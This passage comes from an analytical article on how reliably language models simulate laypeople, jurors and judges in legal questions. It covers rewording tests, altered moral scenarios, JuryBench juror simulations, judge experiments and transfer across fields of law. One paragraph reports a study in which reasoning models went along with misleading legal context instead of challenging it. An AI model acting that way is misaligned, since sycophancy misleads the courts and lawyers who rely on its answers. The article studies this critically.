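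Arbel and Hoffman (2023) made the academic case for this practice a year earlier, in *Generative Interpretation*. Their first example is the litigation after Hurricane Katrina over whether "flood" in an insurance exclusion included water from levees that failed through human negligence. The appeals court ruled that it did, after consulting four dictionaries, an encyclopedia and two treatises. Arbel and Hoffman used embeddings, which represent a text as a long list of numbers so that a computer can measure how close two texts are. Phrases about natural and man-made floods were both close to the policy's clause, while "flood caused by joy" was further away. They took this as easily obtained, replicable support for the court's reading.

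They also concede that results from this method are fragile, which is why they combined ten embedding models, and that no distance marks the point where a meaning becomes unambiguous. They argue that judges already choose among dictionaries, so a model only needs to be harder to misuse than the existing tools. Rewording the question tests this defense, because a judge or lawyer who can change a model's answer by rephrasing the question has at least as much freedom as one who can choose among dictionaries.

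### One question in nine forms

Purushothama and colleagues ran the largest controlled test. They used 138 vignettes about insurance claims, based on 46 policy scenarios, from a 2023 study. In that study, 1,338 Americans judged whether the claims were covered, and each vignette received about 30 answers. The disputed terms include "reasonable steps" and "necessary and reasonable", so some questions are about reasonableness itself.

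In one vignette, Steve's car policy covers damage to the car and to "car accessories (while in or on the car)". A minor accident damages a GPS device that was in the car. The researchers asked the models whether Steve is covered, given how ordinary speakers would understand "accessory". The question had nine logically equivalent wordings, some much harder to follow than others.

The prompt ended with a cue such as "Final answer is:", and the researchers read the probabilities the model gave to the next word or piece of a word. For the plain question,

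p(covered) = p("yes") + p("Yes") + p("YES"),

and p(not covered) is the same sum for "no". Whichever is larger counts as the model's answer. When the question is whether Steve is *not* covered, "no" counts toward covered. No random sampling is involved, so a different answer to another form can't be put down to chance in drawing words.

For each model and vignette, the researchers found the answer that the model gave to most of the nine forms of the question. The last column below, calculated from their counts, shows how often models gave the other answer to each form.

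| Form of the question | Reply that means "covered" | Disagreed with the majority of forms |
|---|---|---|
| Is Steve covered, yes or no? | Yes | 9% |
| Is Steve covered, no or yes? | Yes | 13% |
| Is Steve not covered? | No | 24% |
| Multiple choice, "not covered" listed first | B | 24% |
| Do you agree that Steve is covered? | Yes | 24% |
| Multiple choice, "covered" listed first | A | 39% |
| Do you disagree that Steve is not covered? | Yes | 44% |
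| Do you agree that Steve is not covered? | No | 50% |
| Do you disagree that Steve is covered? | No | 61% |

Across the fifteen models, only 9 of 2,070 combinations of model and vignette produced the same answer to all nine forms of the question. Overall, 32 percent of answers went against the model's own majority answer for that vignette, compared with the 36 percent expected from coin flips.

Much of this comes from small models whose answers barely depend on the vignette. On the plain question, six of the fifteen models gave the same answer to at least 92 percent of the vignettes, and three gave the same answer to all 138. As the table shows, if a model always replies "yes" and always picks option A, its answers count as "covered" on five forms of the question and "not covered" on four. The smallest instruction-trained Llama model split five to four on 129 of the 138 vignettes, as such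 a model would.

GPT-4 was much more consistent, with 18 percent of its answers in the minority, but it still gave both answers to 133 of the 138 vignettes. Most of its inconsistency probably came from the convoluted forms. On the five forms that caused the fewest reversals across all models, GPT-4 gave the same answer every time for 92 vignettes, or two-thirds. That figure is more relevant to a judge who asks plainly, but the researchers dropped the other four forms after seeing the results, and one of those four is an ordinary multiple-choice question, a format that any survey might use.

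### How well the answers matched people's

The researchers also compared each model's p(covered) − p(not covered) with the share of people who said the claim was covered. GPT-4 did best on the plain form of the question, where this difference explained 60 percent of the variation in the human shares (R² = 0.60). The largest instruction-trained Llama model reached 0.52 on its best form, and no other model exceeded 0.27. On one form, that Llama model's answers were negatively correlated with people's.

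GPT-4 gave the majority's answer in 83 percent of the vignettes when the cut-off was chosen using the human data. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority in 61 percent. Purushothama and colleagues argue that an error in one case out of six defeats the purpose of the tool. That may be too strict, because 30 answers to a vignette may not show what most people think. If 55 percent of the population would say "covered", nearly a quarter of 30-person panels would have a majority for "not covered". Purushothama and colleagues also discuss a study by Eric Martínez that used real court cases. In that study, GPT-4 agreed with the lay majority on 78 percent of the items, and on 83 percent of those where the majority was clear. Martínez concluded that models match lay consensus at least as often as courts do. That comparison with courts matters more than the model's error rate to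 a judge deciding whether to consult one.

GPT-4's near-certainty is a more serious problem, because it would mislead a court that wants to know whether reasonable people could differ. By the published line of best fit, when GPT-4 put all its probability on "not covered", about 30 percent of people still said the claim was covered.

One of the worst mismatches between GPT-4 and the human participants may be due to the prompt. In the scenario, Belinda's insurance policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". She fills her bathtub with paint, and the tub cracks and leaks through the floor. Only 17 percent of people thought she was covered, while GPT-4 strongly favored coverage. The obvious objection to her claim is that paint isn't water. But GPT-4's prompt told it to consider how ordinary speakers understand "internal source", and a bathtub plainly is one. The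 human participants were asked only whether the policy covered the claim, so the added phrase may have steered GPT-4 to the wrong issue.

### Two thousand paraphrases and two hand-picked cases

According to Purushothama and colleagues, Jonathan Choi tested rewording by having Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract scenarios from Arbel and Hoffman. The probability that a model gave to one reading over the other varied considerably from paraphrase to paraphrase. The results also depended on the model, its training and how the researcher processed its output.

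The 10,000 paraphrases show that the instability extends beyond a few awkward sentences. They are weaker evidence of how often it affects legal disputes, because they cover only five. Some paraphrases also changed the wording substantially, and even a slight change in meaning may justify a different answer. The nine fixed forms avoid this problem but are less like the ways people naturally rephrase a question.

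Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, looked for subtle edits to Newsom's two queries that would produce the opposite answer, and found them for both "landscaping" and "physically restrained". Because they searched for edits that worked, their result doesn't measure how often an innocent rewording would change the answer. It does show that a lawyer who wants a particular answer could find wording that produces it.

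### Averaging over many wordings

Researchers can use many prompts instead of relying on a single wording. *State of What Art?* recommends this for testing language models generally, and advises choosing how to combine the results based on what researchers need. For legal interpretation, Miller's *Extraordinary Meaning* (2025) proposes generating large numbers of answers and sorting them into categories to find patterns.

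Averaging the estimates from opposite wordings of a question can remove some errors completely. Suppose a model would put the chance that a claim is covered at 60 percent, but has a bias that adds 10 points to its probability of answering "yes" to any yes-or-no question. It answers "yes" with a probability of 70 percent when asked whether the claim is covered, and 50 percent when asked whether the claim is not covered. The second answer implies a 50 percent chance of coverage, so the two estimates average to 60 percent, which is the model's estimate without the bias.

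The bias cancels out only because there are equal numbers of positive and negative questions. With three positive questions and one negative, the average would be 65. The problem is worse with majority votes. In the nine-form test, a model that always says "yes" and picks option A finds for the policyholder by five forms to four. Adding two more negative questions would reverse the verdict. Whoever chooses the wordings therefore has some control over the result, unless they fix the set in advance or draw it at random from a defined population of wordings.

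As with repeated sessions, averaging can't remove an error that all the wordings share. If every paraphrase of Belinda's case asked about "internal source", even 2,000 of them would probably point to the same wrong issue.

### Newer models

The models in the nine-form test were old or small by the standards of 2026. They were GPT-2, a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and models from the Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral and Gemma families. None was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Purushothama and colleagues chose them partly to test Newsom's premise that training on vast amounts of text is enough. The choice makes sense for that purpose, but we can't use their results to estimate how often current models change their answers.

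A 2026 follow-up by Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider collected new human answers to similar vignettes and tested GPT-5 with and without reasoning. According to Purushothama and colleagues, GPT-5 with reasoning was relatively robust to rewording, but its answers still did not correlate well with people's. A stronger model may therefore give more consistent answers without matching people's judgments much better.

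Some of the instability in earlier tests may also have come from how researchers scored the answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models, including some from the GPT and Gemini families, with twelve prompt templates on six sets of questions. When another language model judged whether the answers were correct, the results varied much less across prompts than under methods that used word probabilities or required an exact match. This objection applies less to the nine-form test, which allowed only the answers "covered" and "not covered". Its researchers also read all 1,242 written replies from one large Llama model, and 1,217 agreed with the answer they had taken from the probabilities. They did not check GPT-4's replies this way.

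Reasoning may introduce a different weakness, susceptibility to misleading context. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) gave models legal questions along with such context, including citations. On the paper's index of how well models adhered to their existing knowledge, Llama 3.1 scored 78.2 percent, while the larger reasoning model GPT-OSS 120B scored 43.1 percent. The paper suggests that models trained to reason at length are more inclined to justify the context they are given than to challenge it. These questions tested legal knowledge rather than lay judgment, and the paper added context rather than rewording the questions. But a vignette drafted by one side may contain misleading context too, so the drafter could sway a model even if rephrasing doesn't change its answers.

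### People respond to wording too

People's answers to survey questions depend on phrasing, and people tend to agree with statements put to them. If a human panel gives different answers to two forms of a question, a perfect simulation should too. A rewording test should therefore compare how much the model's answers change with how much people's answers change.

The nine-form test has no such benchmark, because the human participants saw only one plain form. Purushothama and colleagues acknowledge that "do you disagree that John is not covered" is hard even for humans, but nobody knows how often people would have reversed themselves on it. A researcher could find out by randomly assigning a few hundred people to the forms and comparing their shifts with the model's. There is some evidence that models would do worse than people. In a 2024 study by Garcia and colleagues, the framing of moral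 scenarios shifted models' judgments more than people's.

Giving the same answer to every wording is not always desirable. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes how models settle on one meaning for a term that legitimately has several. If people are evenly divided over whether a GPS device is an accessory, a model that answers "yes" to every wording gives no sign of that division. Reversals between wordings can be a sign of it, but an unreliable one, because the small models also reversed their answers on easy vignettes. To tell whether a model's reversals reflect disagreement among people or general instability, a researcher can check whether they are concentrated on the vignettes that divide people.

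### Small changes that should matter

The opposite test keeps most of the words but changes the meaning. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) began with an earlier finding that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's. They chose 30 scenarios and altered each slightly, in one case by a single letter. They randomly assigned American participants, 374 of whom passed an attention check, to rate either the originals or the altered versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models saw some example ratings, then rated both sets ten times each.

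| Original / altered scenario | People's average | GPT-4o-mini's average |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard to shame / shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigned to free wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Set traps to kill stray cats / rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Left children in a car on a hot day for two hours / two seconds | −3.35 → −1.87 | −3.90 → −3.65 |
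| Broke / took a wounded combatant's hand to gain information | −2.30 → −1.16 | −3.94 → −2.59 |

The car scenario is close to a negligence case, and a jury would focus on the length of time. Cutting it from two hours to two seconds shifted people's ratings by about a point and a half, but GPT-4o-mini's by only a quarter of a point. But changing "broke" to "took" shifted the model's ratings slightly more than people's.

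Across all 30 scenarios, every model matched people almost perfectly on the originals and much less well on the altered versions. The last row of the next table is a baseline calculated from the published averages. It rates each scenario as good or bad based only on its original version.

| Rater | Correlation with people, originals | Correlation with people, altered | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
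| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |
| Good-or-bad label from the original | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0 |

The original scenarios were all clearly good or clearly bad, so a correlation of 0.99 shows only that a model can tell the two apart. On the altered versions, GPT-4o-mini did about as well as the baseline, a rater who never noticed the changes. People's average rating changed sign in eight scenarios, but GPT-4o-mini's never did. Llama and Centaur did somewhat better than the baseline. Centaur is a version of Llama trained further on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments, but the extra training made no visible difference here.

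Schröder and colleagues attribute the failure to how models generalize. They think training leads a model to respond alike to similarly worded text, even when the meaning differs. The results fit this explanation, but they also fit the possibility that the models had memorized the original scenarios, which earlier studies had published. The two explanations are equally worrying for a researcher who wants to simulate a new legal dispute.

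Several limitations affect how far the study's results apply to law. Some of the altered scenarios are absurd, such as closing an elevator door on an elderly mosquito, and participants were warned that strange items were not mistakes. People disagreed more about the altered versions, but with nearly 190 raters for each version, the averages are still accurate to within about 0.3 points, so noise in the human data can't explain the gap. The choice of models is a bigger limitation. GPT-4o-mini, which the paper's tables label GPT-4, was a small, cheap model in 2024, and none of the four is a reasoning model. Current models might well notice the difference between two seconds and two hours.

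The models here changed their answers too little, whereas those in Arbel's negligence experiment changed theirs about twice as much as people did when a precaution went from rare to common. The two experiments used different models, but they also changed the wording in different ways. Jaeger's vignettes state what percentage of others take the precaution, which makes it obvious that the number matters. In the altered moral scenarios, the decisive word appears in a familiar sentence with nothing to draw attention to it. A model could overreact to a fact that the vignette highlights and overlook one that it doesn't, and real case files contain many important facts that aren't highlighted.

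Both tests can use the same vignette. Suppose a model allows a grocery store five minutes less to clean up a spill on a busy Saturday than on a quiet morning, but rewording either version can shift its answer by up to two minutes in either direction. If a researcher happened to word the two versions differently, the measured difference could be anywhere from one minute to nine. For the second test, the researcher could change a single word, so that an employee mopped the floor *after* the customer slipped instead of *before*, and also show both versions to a human panel.

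## Simulated jurors and judges deciding whole cases

A vignette tells respondents what happened, but at a trial the facts are often in dispute. In the grocery store case, an employee might testify that the floor was dry at ten o'clock, while the injured customer says the spill had been there for half an hour. Jurors must decide whom to believe before they can judge whether the store took reasonable care. The judge instructs them on the law and on how sure they must be, and lawyers and witnesses try to persuade them. The jurors then deliberate, and in most American criminal trials they must all agree. A model that matches people's answers to vignettes could still go wrong at any of these steps.

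### JuryBench

In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) tested twenty models as criminal jurors on JuryBench, a set of 500 invented American cases. In one case, a woman has killed her partner with a kitchen knife during a fight at home. Her fingerprints are on the knife, but he had threatened her by text message, and the neighbor who saw them arguing gave inconsistent descriptions. She says he came at her with a bottle.

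GPT-5.4 wrote the cases, and a practicing lawyer checked them and flagged 67 for rewriting. Each case has two alternative defendants facing the same evidence, one who fits a common stereotype and one who contradicts it. Each defendant either makes a statement of about fifteen sentences or says nothing. Twelve simulated jurors, spread evenly from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, choose a charge from a list or find the defendant not guilty. An expert placed the charges on a severity scale from 0 (not guilty) to 15, with felonies above 5. Wu reports 432,000 decisions, fewer than the 480,000 the full design would produce.

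The statement left the verdict unchanged in 68 to 86 percent of decisions, depending on the model. On average, it made fifteen of the twenty models harsher, in some cases because a simulated juror took remorse as an admission. The average change ranged from 0.55 points more lenient (Gemini 3 Flash) to 0.59 points harsher (Qwen3). Most models responded more favorably to the statement when the juror's politics suited the defendant's background, and conservative jurors were harsher than liberal ones.

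The prompts encouraged some of these effects, with an instruction to "especially consider the speech from the defendant" and a note that "your role background may affect your decision". The juror profiles, also written by GPT-5.4, include each person's likely perspective as a juror. One liberal juror is described as "likely to emphasize defendant rights", so her leniency may only show that the model followed her description.

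Wu mostly compares these results with patterns known from legal psychology, such as jurors' leniency toward people like themselves. The only human panel consisted of twelve Americans without legal training, who judged 25 of the same cases before and after reading the defendant's statement.

| Respondents, same 25 cases | Average change in severity | More lenient | Harsher | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
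| Twelve people | +0.29 | 13% | 17% | 70% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +0.29 | 14% | 16% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.50 | 16% | 6% | 78% |
| Qwen3 | +0.92 | 11% | 22% | 67% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro matches the people almost exactly, but with twenty models, at least one was likely to come close by chance. The average model missed the human change by 0.31 points, while a guess that the statement had no effect would have missed by 0.29. The human figure is also uncertain, because a few large changes can move the average and only about 50 answers became harsher while about 40 became more lenient. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about a third of the time.

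The comparison covers only changes in severity, not whether people and models reached the same verdicts, so a model that convicted far too often could still do well. Nearly all twelve participants were close to the political center, so Wu left the match between juror and defendant out of the human analysis. JuryBench's findings on political and background bias therefore have no human benchmark on these cases.

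### From individual votes to a jury's verdict

JuryBench leaves out deliberation, so it measures individual votes but not jury verdicts, which also depend on whether jurors persuade each other. For example, if 60 percent of potential jurors would convict and nobody ever changed their mind, twelve independent jurors would unanimously convict about 0.2 percent of the time. If the larger side always persuaded the smaller, about two-thirds of juries would convict and 16 percent would acquit, with the rest starting evenly split.

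Requiring unanimity can also magnify small errors. If each of 12 jurors independently has a 90 percent chance of voting guilty, 28 percent of juries will be unanimous for conviction on the first ballot. A simulation that put the chance at 80 percent would predict 7 percent. Such an error is plausible, because a study led by the psychologist Pekka Santtila found that GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a higher threshold for guilt than human jurors in sexual assault cases. According to NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors*, the models also varied less than human jurors but showed some of the same biases.

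Letting simulated jurors deliberate would not necessarily correct their errors. Twelve personas that run on one model share its errors, and may agree for that reason rather than because one side had the better argument. A direct test would give the same cases to human and simulated juries and compare their first votes, final verdicts and hung-jury rates.

### Models in experiments first run on judges

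Experiments with judges provide a human benchmark for decisions based on a full case file, but judges are not laypeople. In the war crimes appeal that Posner and Saran gave to GPT-4o, the file included a trial judgment of about 164,000 words, an earlier appeal decision of about 37,000, a statute, agreed facts and briefs from both sides. The case concerned an officer who had supplied an army that committed atrocities, and the legal issue was whether the prosecution had to prove that he specifically directed his help toward the crimes. The earlier decision did not require this proof in half of the versions, which favored upholding the conviction, and did require it in the other half, which favored reversal.

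The file was too long for GPT-4o, so the model worked from its own summaries of the trial judgment and the earlier decision. Posner and Saran ran each of the four versions 25 times. The percentages below are calculated from their published differences and regression results.

| Precedent favors | Defendant | Judges who upheld the conviction | Law students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upholding | Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
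| Upholding | Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Reversal | Sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Reversal | Unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |

Most of the gap between GPT-4o and the judges comes from the first row, which has only ten judges, four of whom upheld the conviction. In the paper's first version, Posner and Saran called the model "a formalist judge, not a human judge". A formalist applies the legal rules whatever the consequences. The other rows qualify that conclusion. GPT-4o did respond to precedent, but it still upheld the conviction in 76 percent of runs when precedent favored reversal. Posner and Saran suggest it may be biased toward upholding lower courts. The precedent was also persuasive rather than binding, so a formalist could have departed from it.

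Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. When they asked how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction, it answered 18 for three versions of the case and 17 for the fourth. These answers are close to the judges' overall rate of 74 percent but show almost none of the judges' variation between versions. Telling the model to consider sympathy brought its average answers slightly closer to the judges', but only because it stopped following precedent, and sympathy still had no significant effect.

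When asked to assess the trial court as a legal scholar, the model did respond to how sympathetic the defendant was. Posner and Saran count this as a step closer to how the judges decided, but by their own description the model agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was sympathetic, the opposite of what the judges did.

They also repeated the experiment fourteen times with other models and settings. In twelve of the repetitions, the results were closer to the students' than to the judges', but the differences could still be large. Gemini 3 Pro's rates differed from the students' by an average of 33 percentage points and from the judges' by about 60. GPT-4.1 came within 7 points of the judges at one temperature setting, but at another the gap was 25 points and it responded to precedent in the wrong direction. A researcher who had tested only the first setting might have concluded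 that GPT-4.1 simulates judges well.

In a later experiment, Posner and Saran's *Silicon Formalism* (2026) gave GPT-5 a more ordinary dispute, a car accident case that Klerman and Spamann had put to 61 federal judges. A court had valued the injured passenger's pain and other non-economic losses at $750,000. Nebraska law allowed the full amount, while Kansas law capped it at $250,000, and the judges had to decide which state's law applied. Those told they sat in Wyoming had a rule, which was to apply the law of the place of the accident. Those told they sat in South Dakota had a standard, which was to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The experimenters took that to be the state where both people had lived.

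GPT-5 gave the answer the experimenters counted as correct in all 200 runs, while 52 percent of the judges did. Thirty-two percent of judges chose Kansas when it was counted as correct, and 30 percent chose it when Nebraska was. Making one party more sympathetic had no significant effect on the judges or on GPT-5. Posner and Saran suggest that many judges disliked the cap because it left a badly injured person undercompensated. Their explanation fits the judges' overall preference for Nebraska, but the sample is too small to establish it.

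Nine of the 17 judges in South Dakota who wrongly chose Nebraska wrote that the two people lived in different states, but what matters is where they lived at the time of the accident. GPT-4o made the same mistake in 12 of its 21 wrong answers to that version. Other departures may not have been errors, since Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard has only one permissible answer. If it allows more than one, a court relying on GPT-5's unanimous answers would miss a disagreement it needs to know about.

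More capable models may therefore be worse at simulating judges. Gemini 3 Pro also gave the "correct" answer every time, while GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout did so half the time. Posner and Saran suggest that models learn the official account of judging from legal texts, in which judges only apply the law. Those texts could mislead a model, since sympathy affected the judges' decisions in the war crimes case but none of them mentioned it in their written reasons. Posner and Saran also consider that developers may have trained models to respect the law, and their experiments cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

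*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) suggests that the problem extends to lay judgment. It compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six vignette experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People balanced legal rules against justice in the particular case, which is the kind of balancing that judgments of reasonableness usually require. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and ignored the law when told to do justice. They became somewhat less rigid when asked to predict judges' decisions or consider sympathy, but they remained far more rigid than people, and their decisions varied much less.

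### Real verdicts as a benchmark

Actual verdicts have advantages over experiments as a benchmark, because real jurors hear all the evidence and their decisions have consequences. But most disputes never reach a jury, and those that do are not typical, because parties tend to settle when the likely result is clear. A simulation that predicts trial verdicts well may do worse on disputes that settle, which have no verdicts to check it against. Published opinions are a biased sample for the same reason, and a model may have seen them in training.

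The jurors are not typical either. Wu explains that lawyers on both sides can challenge potential jurors they expect to be hostile. So personas that represent the general public do not represent actual jurors, and neither do JuryBench's twelve evenly spread ideologies.

Each trial also yields only one verdict. If 70 percent of possible juries would convict on the same evidence, a perfect simulation would predict a 70 percent chance of conviction, but the verdict wouldn't show whether the right figure was 70 or 95 percent. To check the figure, a researcher needs many cases for which the simulation predicts about the same chance. If a perfect simulation predicted 70 percent in each of 100 independent cases, about 70 would end in conviction, with a standard error of 4.6 convictions.

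A simulation also has to be more accurate than a guess that ignores the evidence. Suppose 80 of 100 trials end in conviction. A simulation that correctly predicts 70 of the convictions and eight of the acquittals is right 78 percent of the time, but always guessing "guilty" is right 80 percent of the time. The simulation's predictions still contain some information, because it predicts conviction in 88 percent of the trials that end in conviction and 60 percent of those that end in acquittal. Reporting these two rates separately shows the difference, which overall accuracy hides.

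The experiments with judges show how much this baseline matters.

| Experiment | Model's agreement with individual judges | Always giving the judges' commoner answer |
|---|---|---|
| War crimes appeal, GPT-4o | 65% | 74% ("uphold") |
| Car accident, GPT-5 | 52% | 69% ("Nebraska") |

The figure for GPT-4o, calculated from the percentages above, is the chance that a random run agrees with a random judge who saw the same version. The baseline benefits from hindsight because it uses the judges' own more common answer. Even so, guessing that answer every time, regardless of the case file, would have predicted the decision of one of these judges better than GPT-4o did.

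*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared models' criminal sentences with the average sentence that judges gave. Every model was closer to that average than the judges were, which the paper presents as a sign that models can sentence more accurately. But like the annotator test described earlier, this comparison favors typical answers, so a model can do well without reproducing the judges' disagreements.

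## Testing whether accuracy in one field of law carries over to another

Researchers cannot test a simulation on every kind of dispute in which a lawyer or judge might use it. A model that matches people's judgments in negligence cases may not match them in cases about consent, contracts or police stops. A transfer test measures whether a simulation validated in one field of law, population or period is also accurate in another.

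People's competence usually carries over from one kind of case to another. A juror who judges cases about wet floors sensibly will probably judge cases about icy steps sensibly too. Hullman and colleagues warn that when a model's answers resemble people's, researchers tend to expect its performance to generalize as a person's would. Asking the model to explain its answers isn't enough to show whether it will, because the explanations can omit features of the question that systematically affect those answers.

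### The same models in three fields

Arbel's three studies allow a rough first test, because largely the same models took part in all of them. On negligence, Mistral Medium came closest to people overall. Common practice moved its scores by 7.42 points and cost by 1.69, compared with 4.98 and 1.11 for people. On consent, Arbel measured each model's distance from people as

√[(error in consent shift)² + (error in importance shift)²],

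where a shift is the difference in average rating between the lie about reward points and the lie about the item. The last row of the table is a baseline calculated from the human ratings.

| Model | Distance from people on consent | Closer group on hidden fees |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4-Fast | 0.65 | Lay people |
| Kimi K2 | 0.91 | Lay people |
| Mistral Medium | 1.05 | Legally trained people |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2.04 | Lay people |
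| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.27 | Legally trained people |
| A model that rates both lies identically | 1.34 | – |

Mistral Medium fell from first place on negligence to third on consent, but comparing its error with a baseline is more informative than its rank. On consent, its error was only about a fifth smaller than that of a model that ignored the difference between the lies. On negligence, its error by the same formula was 2.5 points, about half the 5.1 points for a model that ignored both practice and cost. So its success on negligence carried over only in part. DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were further from people's judgments on consent than a model that ignored the difference between the lies.

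The order of the top three models on consent may be partly due to chance. If people's ratings varied about as much as they did in the fee study, each human shift has a margin of error of about half a point, so a new human sample could reorder the models. The order also depends on the prompt. Without personas, GPT-5 Chat came closest to people on consent, at 0.89.

Arbel sees the models' success in all three fields as a sign of a "generalizable capacity rather than domain-specific accident". The changing ranking doesn't refute this, because Arbel's claim is about the direction of people's judgments, while the distances also depend on the size of those judgments. But three fields is a small sample, and the fee study adds little because lay people and lawyers ranked its three statements in the same order. Remembering the published studies would also produce success in all three fields, just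 as understanding would.

Arbel's practical conclusion is more cautious than the claim about a general capacity, in that researchers need to validate persona prompts for each combination of model and field. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Chat each reproduced the consent pattern with one type of prompt and failed with the other. Outside law, *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) similarly recommends checking against human answers for each model and each hypothesis.

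### Private dealings and state power

The 25 questions in Patel and colleagues' panel study cover more fields, and all were tested with the same method. The published results are not grouped by field, but they can be, because there are figures for each question. One simple measure of error uses A, the chance that a random model answer is higher than a random human one. The error is the distance between A and 0.5. It is 0 if the model answers tend to be neither higher nor lower than the human ones, and 0.5 if every model answer is higher than every human answer, or every one is lower.

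| Field | Questions | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| State power | 5 | 0.24 | 0.44 (immigrant detention) |
| Contracts, consumers and housing | 11 | 0.17 | 0.44 (attorneys' fees) |
| Safety, nuisance and similar duties | 5 | 0.14 | 0.33 (spending on car safety) |
| Employment | 2 | 0.15 | 0.28 (non-compete restriction) |
| Family | 2 | 0.14 | 0.17 (new dating partners a child meets) |

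The five questions on state power cover traffic stops, waits for trial, immigrant detention, GPS tracking and permits for demonstrations. Their average error is 0.24, compared with 0.16 for the other twenty questions. One would expect this gap if accuracy in private dealings didn't fully carry over to state power, but the evidence is weak. Without immigrant detention, the average drops to 0.19, and five questions picked at random from the 25 would have an average error of at least 0.24 roughly one time in ten. The employment and family groups have two questions each, so they can hardly support any conclusion.

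Errors also vary more within fields than between them. Among the contract questions, the models showed almost no lean on how long someone may take to accept an offer (0.01) but a very large one on attorneys' fees (0.44), so the field of law may be a poor guide to where a model will fail. Errors may instead occur where the models have learned a figure that most people don't know, such as a statutory limit on detention or the going rate for a lawyer. A researcher could test this by sorting the questions in advance by whether such a figure exists.

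### Leaving out one field at a time

A proper transfer test needs many more vignettes per field, and it must keep the researcher from tuning the simulation to the field being tested. It could work like this:

1. Before any testing, the researcher lists the fields in which the simulation may be used, defines a set of vignettes for each and draws some at random.
2. A human panel judges the vignettes from every field on the same scale.
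3. The researcher sets one field aside and uses the others to choose the model, the prompt and all other settings.
4. With these choices fixed, the researcher measures the simulation's error on the field set aside.
5. The researcher repeats steps 3 and 4 for each field, choosing afresh each time, and reports the worst field's error as well as the average.

The third step matters because researchers have many settings to choose from. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) compared 252 combinations of model, settings, demographic detail and question format. Combinations that did well on one criterion, such as ranking participants correctly, often did poorly on another, such as matching the spread of answers. Cummins also repeated part of a published study with 66 alternative combinations, and the correlation between the human and simulated patterns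 ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. A researcher who could see the human answers for the left-out field could therefore probably find a combination that happened to fit them.

The invented example below covers five fields of law and two possible setups, A and B. Each number is the average gap, in percentage points, between the share of people and the share of simulated respondents who call the conduct unreasonable.

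| Setup | Negligence | Consent | Contract | Advertising | Policing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 22 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 9 |

When the researcher leaves out policing, A has an average error of 3.5 points on the other four fields and B has 5.5. The researcher therefore chooses A, which misses by 22 points on policing. When any other field is left out, policing counts toward the choice, so the researcher chooses B, which misses by 6, 5, 6 and 5 points on those four fields. The five errors average 8.8 points. With a limit of 10 points, the simulation would pass on average but fail badly on policing. If 40 percent of people think a police stop is unreasonable, an error of 22 points could turn that minority into a majority of 62 percent.

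Averaging over vignettes instead of fields could hide the failure even more. If only ten of 100 vignettes were about policing, the average error would be about 7 points.

Once the researcher has human answers on policing, B is the obvious setup to use there. The 22-point error still shows how far off a simulation can be in the next field where nobody has human answers. Even passing in all five fields gives limited assurance about a sixth. If the five were a random draw from all fields of law, the simulation would have about a one-in-six chance of doing worse in the sixth than in any of them.

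When each field has few vignettes, the worst field's error is partly due to chance. If the error varies between vignettes with a standard deviation of 12 points, a field's average error has a standard error of 1.9 points with forty vignettes but 5.4 with five, which could easily make one field look much worse than the others.

Economists have used tests of this kind to compare theories. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022) compared standard theories of risky choice with flexible prediction algorithms. The algorithms generally predicted better in the domain they were trained on, but the theories did better in other domains. The method that fits best in familiar fields can therefore transfer badly to new ones.

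Manning and Horton found something similar with prompts. They compared simulated players whose instructions came from a theory of strategic reasoning with others based on historical figures, personality types or instructions to pick particular numbers. Some of the arbitrary prompts matched people in one version of a game but failed in others. In four new games, the theory-based players' prediction error was 53 to 73 percent lower than that of a model without instructions. These games were all close relatives of the original, so the result only modestly supports the idea that accuracy would carry over from negligence to policing. It does suggest that legal simulations could try a prompt based on Tobia's finding that people put the reasonable amount between the average and the ideal.

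### Transfer in other simulations of human behavior

Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, give a real example of an average that hides a failure. They gave three open models the backgrounds of real Taiwanese survey respondents and their answers to 28 questions, then asked the models to predict each person's answers to 14 other questions. The prompt also included the overall distribution of answers to each question.

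The best model gave exactly the right answer 52 percent of the time. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 47 percent. The researchers also trained a random forest, a standard statistical method, on about 960 of the respondents, and it scored 58 percent. The next table shows the models' average on two topics.

| Topic | Three models, average | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Which party would best improve welfare | 67% | 66% |
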